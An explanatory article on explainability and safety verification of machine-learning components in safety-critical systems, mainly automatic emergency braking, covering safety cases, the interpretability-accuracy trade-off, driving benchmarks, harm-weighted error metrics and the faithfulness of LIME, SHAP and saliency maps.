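# Explainability and verified safety in safety-critical machine learning

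## What do "explainable" and "verified safe" mean for a braking system?

Explainability and verified safety are two different grounds for relying on a machine-learning model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A model is explainable to the extent that people can understand why it produces its outputs. Its safety is verified to the extent that tests, mathematical proofs or field data support the claim that it meets stated safety requirements under stated conditions of use. Both matter most in safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Engineers want learned models in such systems largely because these models let a machine work in surroundings that nobody has fully mapped or modelled, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning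 for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

In automatic emergency braking, a camera at the front of the car feeds images to a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, which detects obstacles. A controller, usually a short piece of ordinary code, uses distance and speed to determine whether to apply the brakes. The system can fail by not braking when it should (a missed activation) or by braking when there is no need (a false activation, which drivers call phantom braking). After a false activation, the car behind may run into the braking car.

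### Stopping distance

How much time the system has follows from the distance a car needs to stop:

d = vt + v²/(2b)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between the obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking effect, and b is the deceleration. During the delay the car travels a distance vt, still at speed v. If it then slows at a constant rate, it takes v/b seconds to stop and averages a speed of v/2, so it travels a further v²/(2b).

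A detector that eventually recognises a child in the road may be no better than one that never does. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a car decelerating at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, takes about 12 metres to stop once braking starts. Each half-second of delay adds about 7 metres. If a child is standing 15 metres ahead, a car that brakes at once stops 3 metres short. A car that brakes half a second late has 8 metres left when braking starts, and hits the child at about 29 km/h.

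In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a working system of this kind that they built to run in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object, it calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A second model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects implausible detections, such as pedestrians in the air. The system brakes, at full force, only if the detection passes these checks. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds, and several of the system's numerical requirements apply to pedestrians within 80 metres.

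### Interpretable models, post hoc explanations and open code

"Explainable" covers at least two technical approaches, which the Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) distinguishes. One is to use an interpretable model, simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. The braking controller is usually interpretable. An engineer can work out by hand what a rule such as "brake if the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds" will do.

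The other approach leaves the complicated model as it is and adds a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to explain the model's output. For a braking network, this could be a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the camera image that most affected the result, or a counterfactual, which describes a change to the scene that would have reversed the result. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring the influence of each input, are also post hoc. Because these explanations come from outside the model, they can be wrong about it. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually caused the output, but an unfaithful one may sound just as plausible.

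The Royal Society uses "transparent" for a system whose code or data is accessible, which is different from being explainable. SMIRK is highly transparent in this sense, because Borg and colleagues released the code, the trained models, 185 gigabytes of annotated images and the entire safety argument. But they also write that its models "do not actively explain their outputs". Anyone can download the pedestrian detector and read every number in it without learning why it missed a particular person. That makes it an opaque model, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output even with full access. A system can also be explainable without being transparent, as when a manufacturer keeps secret a three-line rule that its own engineers fully understand.

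### Who wants an explanation

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists eight groups with an interest in explanations, including drivers, regulators, insurers and the courts. These groups want quite different things from an explanation.

The engineer wants to repair the system. If the detector has missed a child, the remedy might be more training images of children, a lower detection threshold or another sensor, depending on the cause. To choose between them, the engineer needs both a local explanation, which covers one output, and a global explanation, which covers the model's overall behaviour and so helps to show whether the miss was isolated or part of a pattern.

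The operator, here the driver, can do little with an explanation during braking. A full stop from 50 km/h takes 1.7 seconds, so SMIRK has no driver display. An explanation is more useful beforehand, to teach the driver when the system is likely to fail, or afterwards, when the driver is deciding whether to leave it switched on. For more automated cars, McDermid and colleagues see a use for explanations during the drive, when the car hands back control and the driver must understand the situation quickly.

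A regulator decides whether the car may go on sale. It would use a global explanation to check that the model relies on sensible features of the scene and is fit for its purpose, whether or not the law requires the manufacturer to supply one.

An injured person wants an account of a single event, to contest what happened or claim compensation. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods describe a model but do not justify what it did. A saliency map might show that the network gave little weight to a pedestrian in dark clothes, but not whether the manufacturer was right to accept more missed pedestrians in exchange for less phantom braking, or to train on the images it chose. People made those decisions, so the injured person's lawyer may learn more from the development records than from any analysis of the network.

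### What "verified safe" consists of

Even a safe system carries some risk. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and count a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. As first adopted, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defined a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The regulation covers fully automated vehicles, not driver-assistance braking.

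To check a system against such a goal, engineers need a specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use a standard formula from requirements engineering to show where it fits:

D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement on the world, which is that the car does not hit pedestrians. S is the specification of the machine, which is that it brakes whenever it detects a pedestrian within a set distance. D is the set of domain assumptions, such as that pedestrians are visible to the camera. The formula means that if D holds and the machine satisfies S, then R follows. A car can therefore meet its specification and still hit someone if an assumption is false.

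Verification checks that the system meets its specification. Engineers mostly do this by testing; formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. Validation checks that meeting the specification keeps people safe in use. Borg and colleagues explain that in practice, under ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any breakdown, verification covers the dangerous scenarios that developers already know about, and validation is the search for unknown ones.

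A braking system can be unsafe even when nothing has broken. The European Commission separates functional safety, which covers malfunctions such as a dead sensor, from operational safety, which includes missed or false detections by equipment that has no fault. Most concerns about learned perception fall under operational safety.

These checks hold only within the system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions engineers designed it for. SMIRK's domain includes only single-lane rural roads in clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h. Evidence from that domain does not show that the system is safe on a wet city street at night.

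*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence and tied to a particular context, that a system is free of unreasonable risk. The paper stresses that test reports alone are not enough for an automated vehicle, because somebody has to argue how the reports together show that the vehicle is safe and why their assumptions will continue to hold on the road. Governments adopted the first global UN rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, and these rules take a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

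SMIRK's safety case is a detailed example of such an argument. It starts from the requirement that the system shall brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" leads to a requirement to recognise pedestrians, and the "only if" to a requirement to reject input unlike the training data. These are then made numerical. For example, the detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. That figure counts single images, and the camera supplies ten a second, so a further requirement covers runs of five: in 99% of them, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. Five images take half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. The numerical requirements depend on requirements for the data, which in turn depend on the test images. The only child among the simulated pedestrians appears in the final verification set but not in SMIRK's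 own training images, so the result for children tests whether the detector can handle a kind of pedestrian missing from those images. In all, 34 documents and data sets support the argument, which covers a single component in a nearly empty landscape.

### Why learned models strain traditional assurance

Conventional safety engineering relies on a chain of steps that an inspector can follow. Engineers identify the hazards, derive safety requirements, refine these into a design and then code, and test each stage against the one before. If the brakes fail to engage, somebody can trace the failure back to a line of code and from there to the requirement it should have satisfied.

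*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) identifies two places where the chain breaks with a learned model. The first is the specification. Nobody can write down a complete rule for what counts as a pedestrian, which is why the model is trained on examples. The second is the code. A reviewer who opens the file finds numbers rather than a rule such as "if pedestrian, then brake". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a group largely from aircraft, rail and car companies, explains that data determine what a learned algorithm does, rather than instructions as in a classical one.

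*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) proposes that engineers validate the training data as a new type of specification, and trace individual neurons to features of the scene instead of tracing code to requirements. Salay and Czarnecki reject the use of training data as a specification, because a specification covers every case of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set is a finite sample that may leave out the rare and dangerous cases. They seem to be right about this, although their own remedy, partial specifications, is also a compromise.

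They also estimated what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main car-industry standard for malfunctions in electronic systems, would still apply to a learned component, giving more weight to the methods that the standard recommends more strongly. With a specification but an uninterpretable model, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods still apply. With an interpretable model but no specification, about half of each do. An uninterpretable model therefore mainly rules out inspection and similar desk work, and nearly all the testing methods still apply as long as there is a specification to test against. These figures are the two researchers' judgements about a list of methods and do not measure how many crashes each method prevents. They also treat the two problems separately, whereas a pedestrian detector has both.

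The National Academies give a longer list of difficulties. Learned models are statistical and make some errors even after good training. They are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and they have trouble recognising such inputs. Their internals are hard to understand. Small deliberate changes to an image can cause large mistakes. Only one of these five difficulties is a lack of explanation, and explaining the network's reasoning perfectly would not change its error rate.

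### Evidence about why and evidence about what

An explanation is evidence about why a system acts as it does, while a test or a proof is evidence about what it does. A system can have either without the other.

A controller that brakes whenever an object comes within 15 metres is easy to explain, but at 50 km/h, with half a second of delay, it will hit a stationary pedestrian at 29 km/h every time. Anyone who knows the stopping-distance formula can find this fault by reading the rule. Reading the controller's rules would not reveal the faults in a system that Bennaceur and colleagues studied. Their brake controller was readable and fully predictable, but it acted on the output of a learned pedestrian detector. When they varied the scene in a simulator, the car failed to brake properly for some children, for some pedestrians crossing from left to right, and in some bad weather. This kind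 of search doesn't measure how common failures are, but it does show that a braking system with readable logic can still be unsafe.

SMIRK is the opposite case. Nobody can say which image features lead its detector to recognise a pedestrian, yet Borg and colleagues argue from requirements and test results that the component is safe enough for its small simulated environment. They warn against ever installing it in a real vehicle. They ranked reliability as a high priority for the system and interpretability as a medium one.

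The two kinds of evidence can still inform each other. Suppose a braking network was tested only at marked crossings and had learned to respond to the painted stripes rather than to pedestrians. It would pass, and more tests at marked crossings would not reveal the problem. A faithful explanation would reveal it, and the engineers would learn that the network could fail on any road without stripes.

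## Are less explainable models more accurate, and are more accurate models safer?

Engineers often choose an opaque model because they expect it to be more accurate than an interpretable one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, describes this supposed trade-off, in which models become harder to interpret as engineers make them more complex to improve performance. The survey also notes that more complex models are not always more accurate.

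Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, state the claim more exactly: for some real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable, and vice versa. This is plausible because the properties that help a model fit complicated data also make it hard to follow. Larger models have more parts to examine. A neural network spreads what it has learned over many units, whereas each branching point of a decision tree (a flowchart of questions about the input) has a plain meaning. In a linear model, each input adds its own amount to the output, but in a network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

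### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off between explainability and accuracy. She points out that a chart of this trade-off by DARPA, the US defence research agency, was not based on data and had no units on either axis. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. She writes that deep networks often do no better than much simpler models on well-prepared data of this kind.

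One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with just three if-then rules, based on age, sex and past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models have similar rates of false positives and false negatives. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its maker keeps it secret, so this comparison is weak evidence about neural networks. It does show that a model with many inputs can be no more accurate than one with few. More inputs also create more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

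CORELS finds its rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule, so at λ = 0.01 an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Interpretable models can also help engineers improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms run on the same fixed data differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, because it exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how they were produced.

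Rudin also explains why accurate simple models might exist in many fields. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set is the set of all models that come close to the best accuracy anyone has achieved. If L(f) is the error of a model f, and L* is the lowest error found, then the set is

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the engineer will accept. Her argument starts from the fact that data are finite and so cannot single out one best model. With 1,000 test cases, for example, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which makes it hard to say whether a model at 91% is really better. Many quite different models may therefore fit about equally well. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is that some simple function behaves much like one of its members, in which case the simple function belongs to the set too.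 An engineer who searches only among simple models then has a good chance of finding one that is nearly as accurate as the best opaque model.

This argument is about what is likely, and it depends on the Rashomon set being large. Crook and colleagues object that Rudin gives no independent reason to believe that such sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. Even if a simple model exists, it may take too long to find. For example, no known algorithm finds the best decision tree quickly in every case. They also point out that a decision tree stops being easy to follow once it is large enough.

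### Recent results on tables of data

The interpretable models that do best on tables are mostly additive. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), for example, calculates its score as

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fⱼₖ is a surface for a pair of inputs. A person can plot every term and see how much it contributes. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

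A larger and more recent comparison is less favourable to interpretable models. The benchmark that *TabArena* (2025) introduced ranks models across 51 datasets by Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess. A rating of 1,000 matches a random forest (a large group of decision trees that vote) with default settings, as *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten datasets for every one it loses. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a new tabular model, gives the standings for October 2026, which include these:

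| Model | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best result on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, tuned | Interpretable | 949 | 34.6% |
| EBM, tuned | Interpretable | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Opaque | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| LimiX-2 | Opaque | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque | 1,957 | 4.4% |

XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, was among the leading opaque methods when Rudin wrote. On these ratings, it should beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, by a modest margin. LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular belong to a newer class of networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables. The EBM should beat Kumo-Tabular on about one dataset in 70. Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against the opaque models of 2018 but much less well against those of 2026. The best results are still improving quickly. The average gap for a neural network called RealMLP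 grew from 6.4% in the benchmark's first standings, in June 2025, to 15.1% in October 2026, presumably because stronger models had arrived.

An Elo rating reflects how often a model wins, so a higher-rated model may be only slightly better. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable and tests it on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The network scored within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and 0.06 below it on the seventh. Logistic regression, a much simpler interpretable model, scored 0.36 on one dataset where XGBoost scored 0.97. The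 loss in performance from using an interpretable model thus depends heavily on which one the engineer tries.

Whether less explainable models are more accurate also depends on how strictly the engineer defines "interpretable". In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the surfaces an EBM learns are often too irregular for a practitioner to understand or check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative allows only simple, smooth surfaces. On six datasets, it roughly matched the accuracy of additive models without pairwise terms and came close to that of models with them.

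### Images, and a revised trade-off

Camera images are a harder test for Rudin's view. If a table has columns for distance and closing speed, an engineer can divide the first by the second to get the time to collision, and a one-line braking rule based on that time works quite well. An image has only pixel values. People recognise a pedestrian easily but cannot explain how in terms of pixels, and Crook and colleagues call such features unengineerable. Decades of hand-designed image features gave poor results, and deep networks that learned their own features did far better.

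Rudin agrees that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks engineers can build some interpretability into the networks. Her group added a layer that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. For example, the network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network uses these comparisons to produce its answer, so they are not post hoc explanations. The networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A person can see which image parts the network matched, although the measure of similarity is itself learned.

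There is a little similar evidence from driving. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a network designed to be more interpretable came fourth of 31 entries on a public leaderboard for the CARLA driving simulator. It scored 12% higher than the paper's reproduction of the network it was based on. This shows that making a driving network more interpretable need not make it drive worse, though one entry on an old leaderboard is not enough to settle the question.

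Crook and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is real for some tasks, but that it also depends on development time. With more time, a team can often find a model that improves on both, but when time is fixed it has to choose between them. The nature of the data limits what is possible, and the risks of the application determine how much each should count. They also argue that if a team would spend a year building an interpretable model, the fair comparison is with an opaque model that the team has spent a year trying to explain.

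Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, provide some evidence that time matters. They ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, and those that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train. EBMs and methods that search for a formula were usually best at predicting numbers. No method was reliably best at assigning categories, so a team may have to try several for that task.

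### Modular and end-to-end driving

The explainability of a self-driving car depends on the design of the whole system. A modular system works in stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control operates the steering and brakes. Engineers can read what passes between the stages, so if the car hits a pedestrian, they can check whether the pedestrian was on the list. An end-to-end network maps sensor data directly to driving commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes an early example, ALVINN, a vehicle that in 1989 steered itself using a camera, a laser range finder and a network with 29 units in its middle layer.

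*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reports that the car industry generally sees the choice between modular and end-to-end systems as a trade-off between safety and explainability. In a modular system, errors in one stage carry over into the next, and information gets lost between stages. For example, a detector that reports only a box labelled "pedestrian" leaves out which way the person is looking. End-to-end training avoids these problems by adjusting every part of the network for driving.

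Experiments have not shown that learned systems generally drive better. Many of them use nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates traffic from recorded drives. PDM-Closed, a planner built from handwritten rules, uses a standard car-following formula to propose several paths along the lane, simulates each one, scores the results and drives the best. The Diffusion Planner learned to plan from examples. *FlowDrive* (2025) reports these scores out of 100:

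| nuPlan test | PDM-Closed (rules) | Diffusion Planner (learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scenes, other cars repeat their recorded movements | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| Standard scenes, other cars react | 92.1 | 82.4 |
| Hard scenes, other cars repeat their recorded movements | 65.1 | 76.0 |
| Hard scenes, other cars react | 75.2 | 69.2 |

Rule-based planners do better in three of the four comparisons, but the benchmark favours them somewhat. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) notes that PDM-Closed chooses its path with a formula much like the benchmark's scoring formula. Rule-based planners scored lower when *nuPlan-R* (2025) made the simulated traffic react more realistically. Planners on nuPlan are given the true positions of other road users, so these results don't measure how well a system perceives them.

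The results are different in tests that include perception. *ETA* (2025) reports that modular systems did worse than end-to-end ones on the second version of the CARLA leaderboard, though there were only a few entries and all scored extremely low.

The two designs also overlap. UniAD, an end-to-end system, has separate modules for tracking objects, mapping the road and predicting movement, all feeding a learned planner. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* describes systems of this kind that sometimes drive better when a complete textbook planner replaces the learned one. On nuPlan, *Mosaic* (2026) finds that adding a rule-based part substantially improves learned planners, and that such hybrids are currently the most effective type.

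*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) warns that researchers use different datasets and simulators, which makes systematic comparison difficult. These results all come from simulation, and none is a crash rate. They suggest that readable planning reduces performance little, if at all, at least when perception is good. They give no reason to expect the same for perception, which relies on learned networks in both designs.

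### Why the more accurate system can be the more dangerous one

Even where an opaque model is more accurate, it may not be safer. Suppose a car makes one million braking decisions, 100 of them in real emergencies. One system never brakes, so it is correct 99.99% of the time but misses every emergency. Another brakes in 99 of the emergencies but also brakes 1,000 times unnecessarily, so it is correct about 99.9% of the time.

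| | Never brakes | Brakes in most emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies handled | 0 | 99 |
| Missed activations | 100 | 1 |
| False activations | 0 | 1,000 |
| Correct decisions | 999,900 | 998,999 |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 99.90% |

The system that never brakes is more accurate but useless. Accuracy is misleading here because emergencies are so rare that almost all the decisions counted are easy ones. Recall and precision are much more informative about the system that does brake. Its recall, the share of emergencies in which it brakes, is 99%. Its precision, the share of its activations that are justified, is only 9%, because 1,000 of its 1,099 activations are false.

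Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. To compare safety, an engineer has to weight mistakes by the harm they do:

expected harm = M × h_M + F × h_F

M and F are the numbers of missed and false activations, and h_M and h_F are the average harm each causes. The system that never brakes causes 100h_M of harm. The other system causes h_M + 1,000h_F, which is less if a missed activation does more than about ten times as much harm as a false one. That ratio seems likely on city streets, where most false activations only jolt the passengers. It is less certain on a busy motorway, where a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a fatal crash.

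The same weights determine when a car should brake. If a model estimates the probability of an emergency as p, braking is better when p × h_M is greater than (1 − p) × h_F. If a missed activation is 99 times as harmful as a false one, the car should brake whenever p is above 1%. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning about one in a hundred of the scenes it rates at 1% are emergencies. If the model gives 0.5% when the true probability is 2%, the car will not brake when it should. AUC would not reveal this error, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if every probability is halved.

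The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) warns that a single accuracy figure can misrepresent reliability, and asks regulators to require results for subgroups. In the example, the one missed emergency might be the only one that involved a wheelchair user. Recall would then be 99% overall and zero for wheelchair users. A single case is far too few to establish how well the system detects emergencies involving wheelchair users, and the overall figure would hide that uncertainty.

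### Distribution shift

All these figures apply only to conditions like those of the test. Distribution shift occurs when the conditions in use differ from those in which engineers trained or tested the model. The inputs may change, as when snow covers the road. The meaning of an input may change, as when a flashing light signals roadworks in one country and a school bus in another. The frequency of events may also change, as when emergencies become more or less common.

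If emergencies become more or less common, the results can change even if the model performs exactly as before. Suppose the system that caught 99 emergencies moves to streets near schools, where there are 1,000 emergencies per million decisions. It still catches 99% of them and brakes falsely in 0.1% of other scenes. It now misses 10 emergencies instead of one, and about half of its braking is justified instead of 9%. An engineer can calculate this in advance. When the inputs themselves change, the error rates change too, by an amount that an engineer can't calculate from the old test results.

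Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on some images. The word identified the type of X-ray machine and gave no direct information about the patient's lungs. Such a network can do well in tests and then fail when a hospital buys new equipment. Rudin believes that an interpretable model, or even an explanation of this one, would have exposed the problem. The Royal Statistical Society recommends that anyone using AI for high-stakes decisions check whether the data the system receives resemble its training data, and show how the system performs when they do not.

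### When the car changes the scene

A driving system's own actions also cause distribution shift. The cheapest way to test one, called open-loop testing, is to replay a recorded drive and measure how closely the system's planned path matches the path the human drove. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) explains that this never exposes the model to the consequences of its actions. Suppose the human, driving at 50 km/h, brakes hard for a pedestrian, and the model would have braked half a second later. In the replay, the next image still comes from the human's car, which is already slowing down. At the end of that half-second on the road, the model's car would be about a metre ahead of where the human's car was and still at full speed, a situation the recording does not contain. Braking equally hard from there, it would stop nearly 7 metres beyond where the human's car stopped. Any further mistake would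 take it even further from the recorded drive.

Closed-loop testing lets the system drive, usually in a simulator, so that each action affects what happens next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Open-loop scores often penalise safe paths that differ from the human driver's, and they usually don't reflect how other road users would respond. Closed-loop results depend on details of the simulator and on chance.

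A system's accuracy on recorded drives can be a poor guide to how well it drives. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant correlation between how closely a system matched the human driver's path and how well it drove in simulation. UniAD had the smallest error on recorded drives but the second-worst driving score. They also cite earlier work in which a simple network matched the best results on one dataset of recorded drives using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or anything on it.

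More careful open-loop tests are better at predicting closed-loop performance. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90, across eight systems, between closed-loop driving scores and an open-loop score that checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Some rankings still differed between the two tests. On recorded drives, SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and came third overall, but it came fifth in simulation. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, which is doubtful because they say the version of the simulator's scoring they used measures speed separately. *DriveE2E* (2025), which tested five systems on more varied scenes, also found that the best system on recorded drives was not the best in simulation, although the worst system was the same in both.

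A closed-loop score is not a direct measure of safety either. Under one of the scoring systems that Wang and colleagues describe, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5, and each instance of driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. A car that drives too slowly twice has its score multiplied by 0.49, which is slightly worse than the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

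## Do explanations report what the model actually does?

A post hoc explanation is evidence about an opaque model only if it is faithful to the model, and people usually cannot judge faithfulness by looking at the explanation.

### LIME

LIME explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around one input. It first makes many altered copies of the input, for example by hiding patches of a camera image. It runs the opaque model f on each copy z and gives the copy a weight w(z), which is larger the more the copy resembles the original. It then finds the linear model g that minimises

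Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

usually with a limit on how many inputs g may use. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The formula for stopping distance shows what these coefficients mean. With half a second of delay and a deceleration of 8 m/s², each extra metre per second of speed adds 2.2 metres to a car's stopping distance at about 50 km/h and 4.0 metres at about 100 km/h. LIME would report roughly these numbers as the weights for speed. Each weight is accurate only for small changes around its own case. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) calls such explanations rationalisations, because a straight line can approximate a curve only near one point and does not reveal the model's internal workings.

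### SHAP

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the input features, and the gain is the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output.

Suppose a model scores the urgency of braking from two features, whether an object is near and whether the car is going fast. The score is 100 if both are true, 20 if only the object is near, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 30. Among cases where the object is near, the average is 60, and among cases where the car is fast, it is 50. To explain a score of 100, SHAP adds the two features in each possible order and averages the changes:

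nearness = ½ × [(60 − 30) + (100 − 50)] = 40

speed = ½ × [(50 − 30) + (100 − 60)] = 30

The two values add up to 70, the gap between this score and the average. If the object were far away, the score would fall by 100, so the value of 40 does not measure that change.

With 30 features, calculating each feature's exact Shapley value requires over 500 million combinations, so the SHAP software estimates the values. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared these estimates with exact values for 3,200 predictions by models small enough for exact calculation. The estimates ranked all the features in the same order as the exact values in only 3.5% of cases.

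### Saliency maps

The simplest kind of saliency map gives each pixel x the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is how fast the score S for "pedestrian" changes as that pixel gets brighter. GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer, where each unit covers a patch of the image, so it marks regions rather than single pixels. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, which gives a sharper picture. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, then multiplies each pixel's total by how much that pixel changed.

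In a saliency map, a bright patch over a pedestrian means that the network's score is sensitive to that part of the image. It does not show whether the network responded to the person's outline, coat or shadow, or whether it would detect a different pedestrian.

### Randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for saliency maps that do not require knowing the correct explanation. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the network should change. The second shuffles the labels on the training images and trains a network until it has memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

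Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and learns nothing from data. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values changed almost at once, but a bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers were random. A map from a braking network could therefore outline a pedestrian neatly even if the network had learned nothing about pedestrians.

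The network trained on shuffled labels also has a known defect, but Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake its integrated-gradients maps for legitimate ones. SHAP can miss defects too. Kumar found in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) that when a model of earthquake damage broke a safety rule, SHAP could rank the feature responsible last of four.

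Later work made the verdict on guided backpropagation less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of the first test depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, even a random network's map is likely to highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version, with maps that highlighted whichever object determined the label. Failing the 2018 tests therefore does not prove that a method is useless. Because nobody knows what the correct map is, a pass does not prove that the maps are right either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors, the kind of network used in braking, so engineers can check a saliency method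 on such a network before relying on it.

### The proof about SHAP

The objection to SHAP is mathematical and applies even to exact Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the output. A set is minimal if removing any feature would end the guarantee.

Their first example can be put in terms of a car that brakes based on radar in the dark and on a camera in daylight. Suppose it is dark, the radar detects nothing and the camera detects a pedestrian. The car does not brake. Darkness and the lack of a radar detection guarantee this whatever the camera detects, so the camera is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8. If both sensors detect the pedestrian in the dark, the car brakes. Darkness is relevant in this case because, together with a radar detection, it guarantees braking, but its Shapley value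 is zero.

Both results come from averaging. The camera gets 1/8 because the calculation includes daylight scenes, in which the camera matters. Darkness gets zero because it raises the average output in one combination with the other features and lowers it equally in another. These values are correct as averages over all scenes, but they would mislead an investigator who wanted to know why the car ignored this particular pedestrian.

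*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar failures in models whose outputs vary smoothly. These proofs don't show how often such failures occur.

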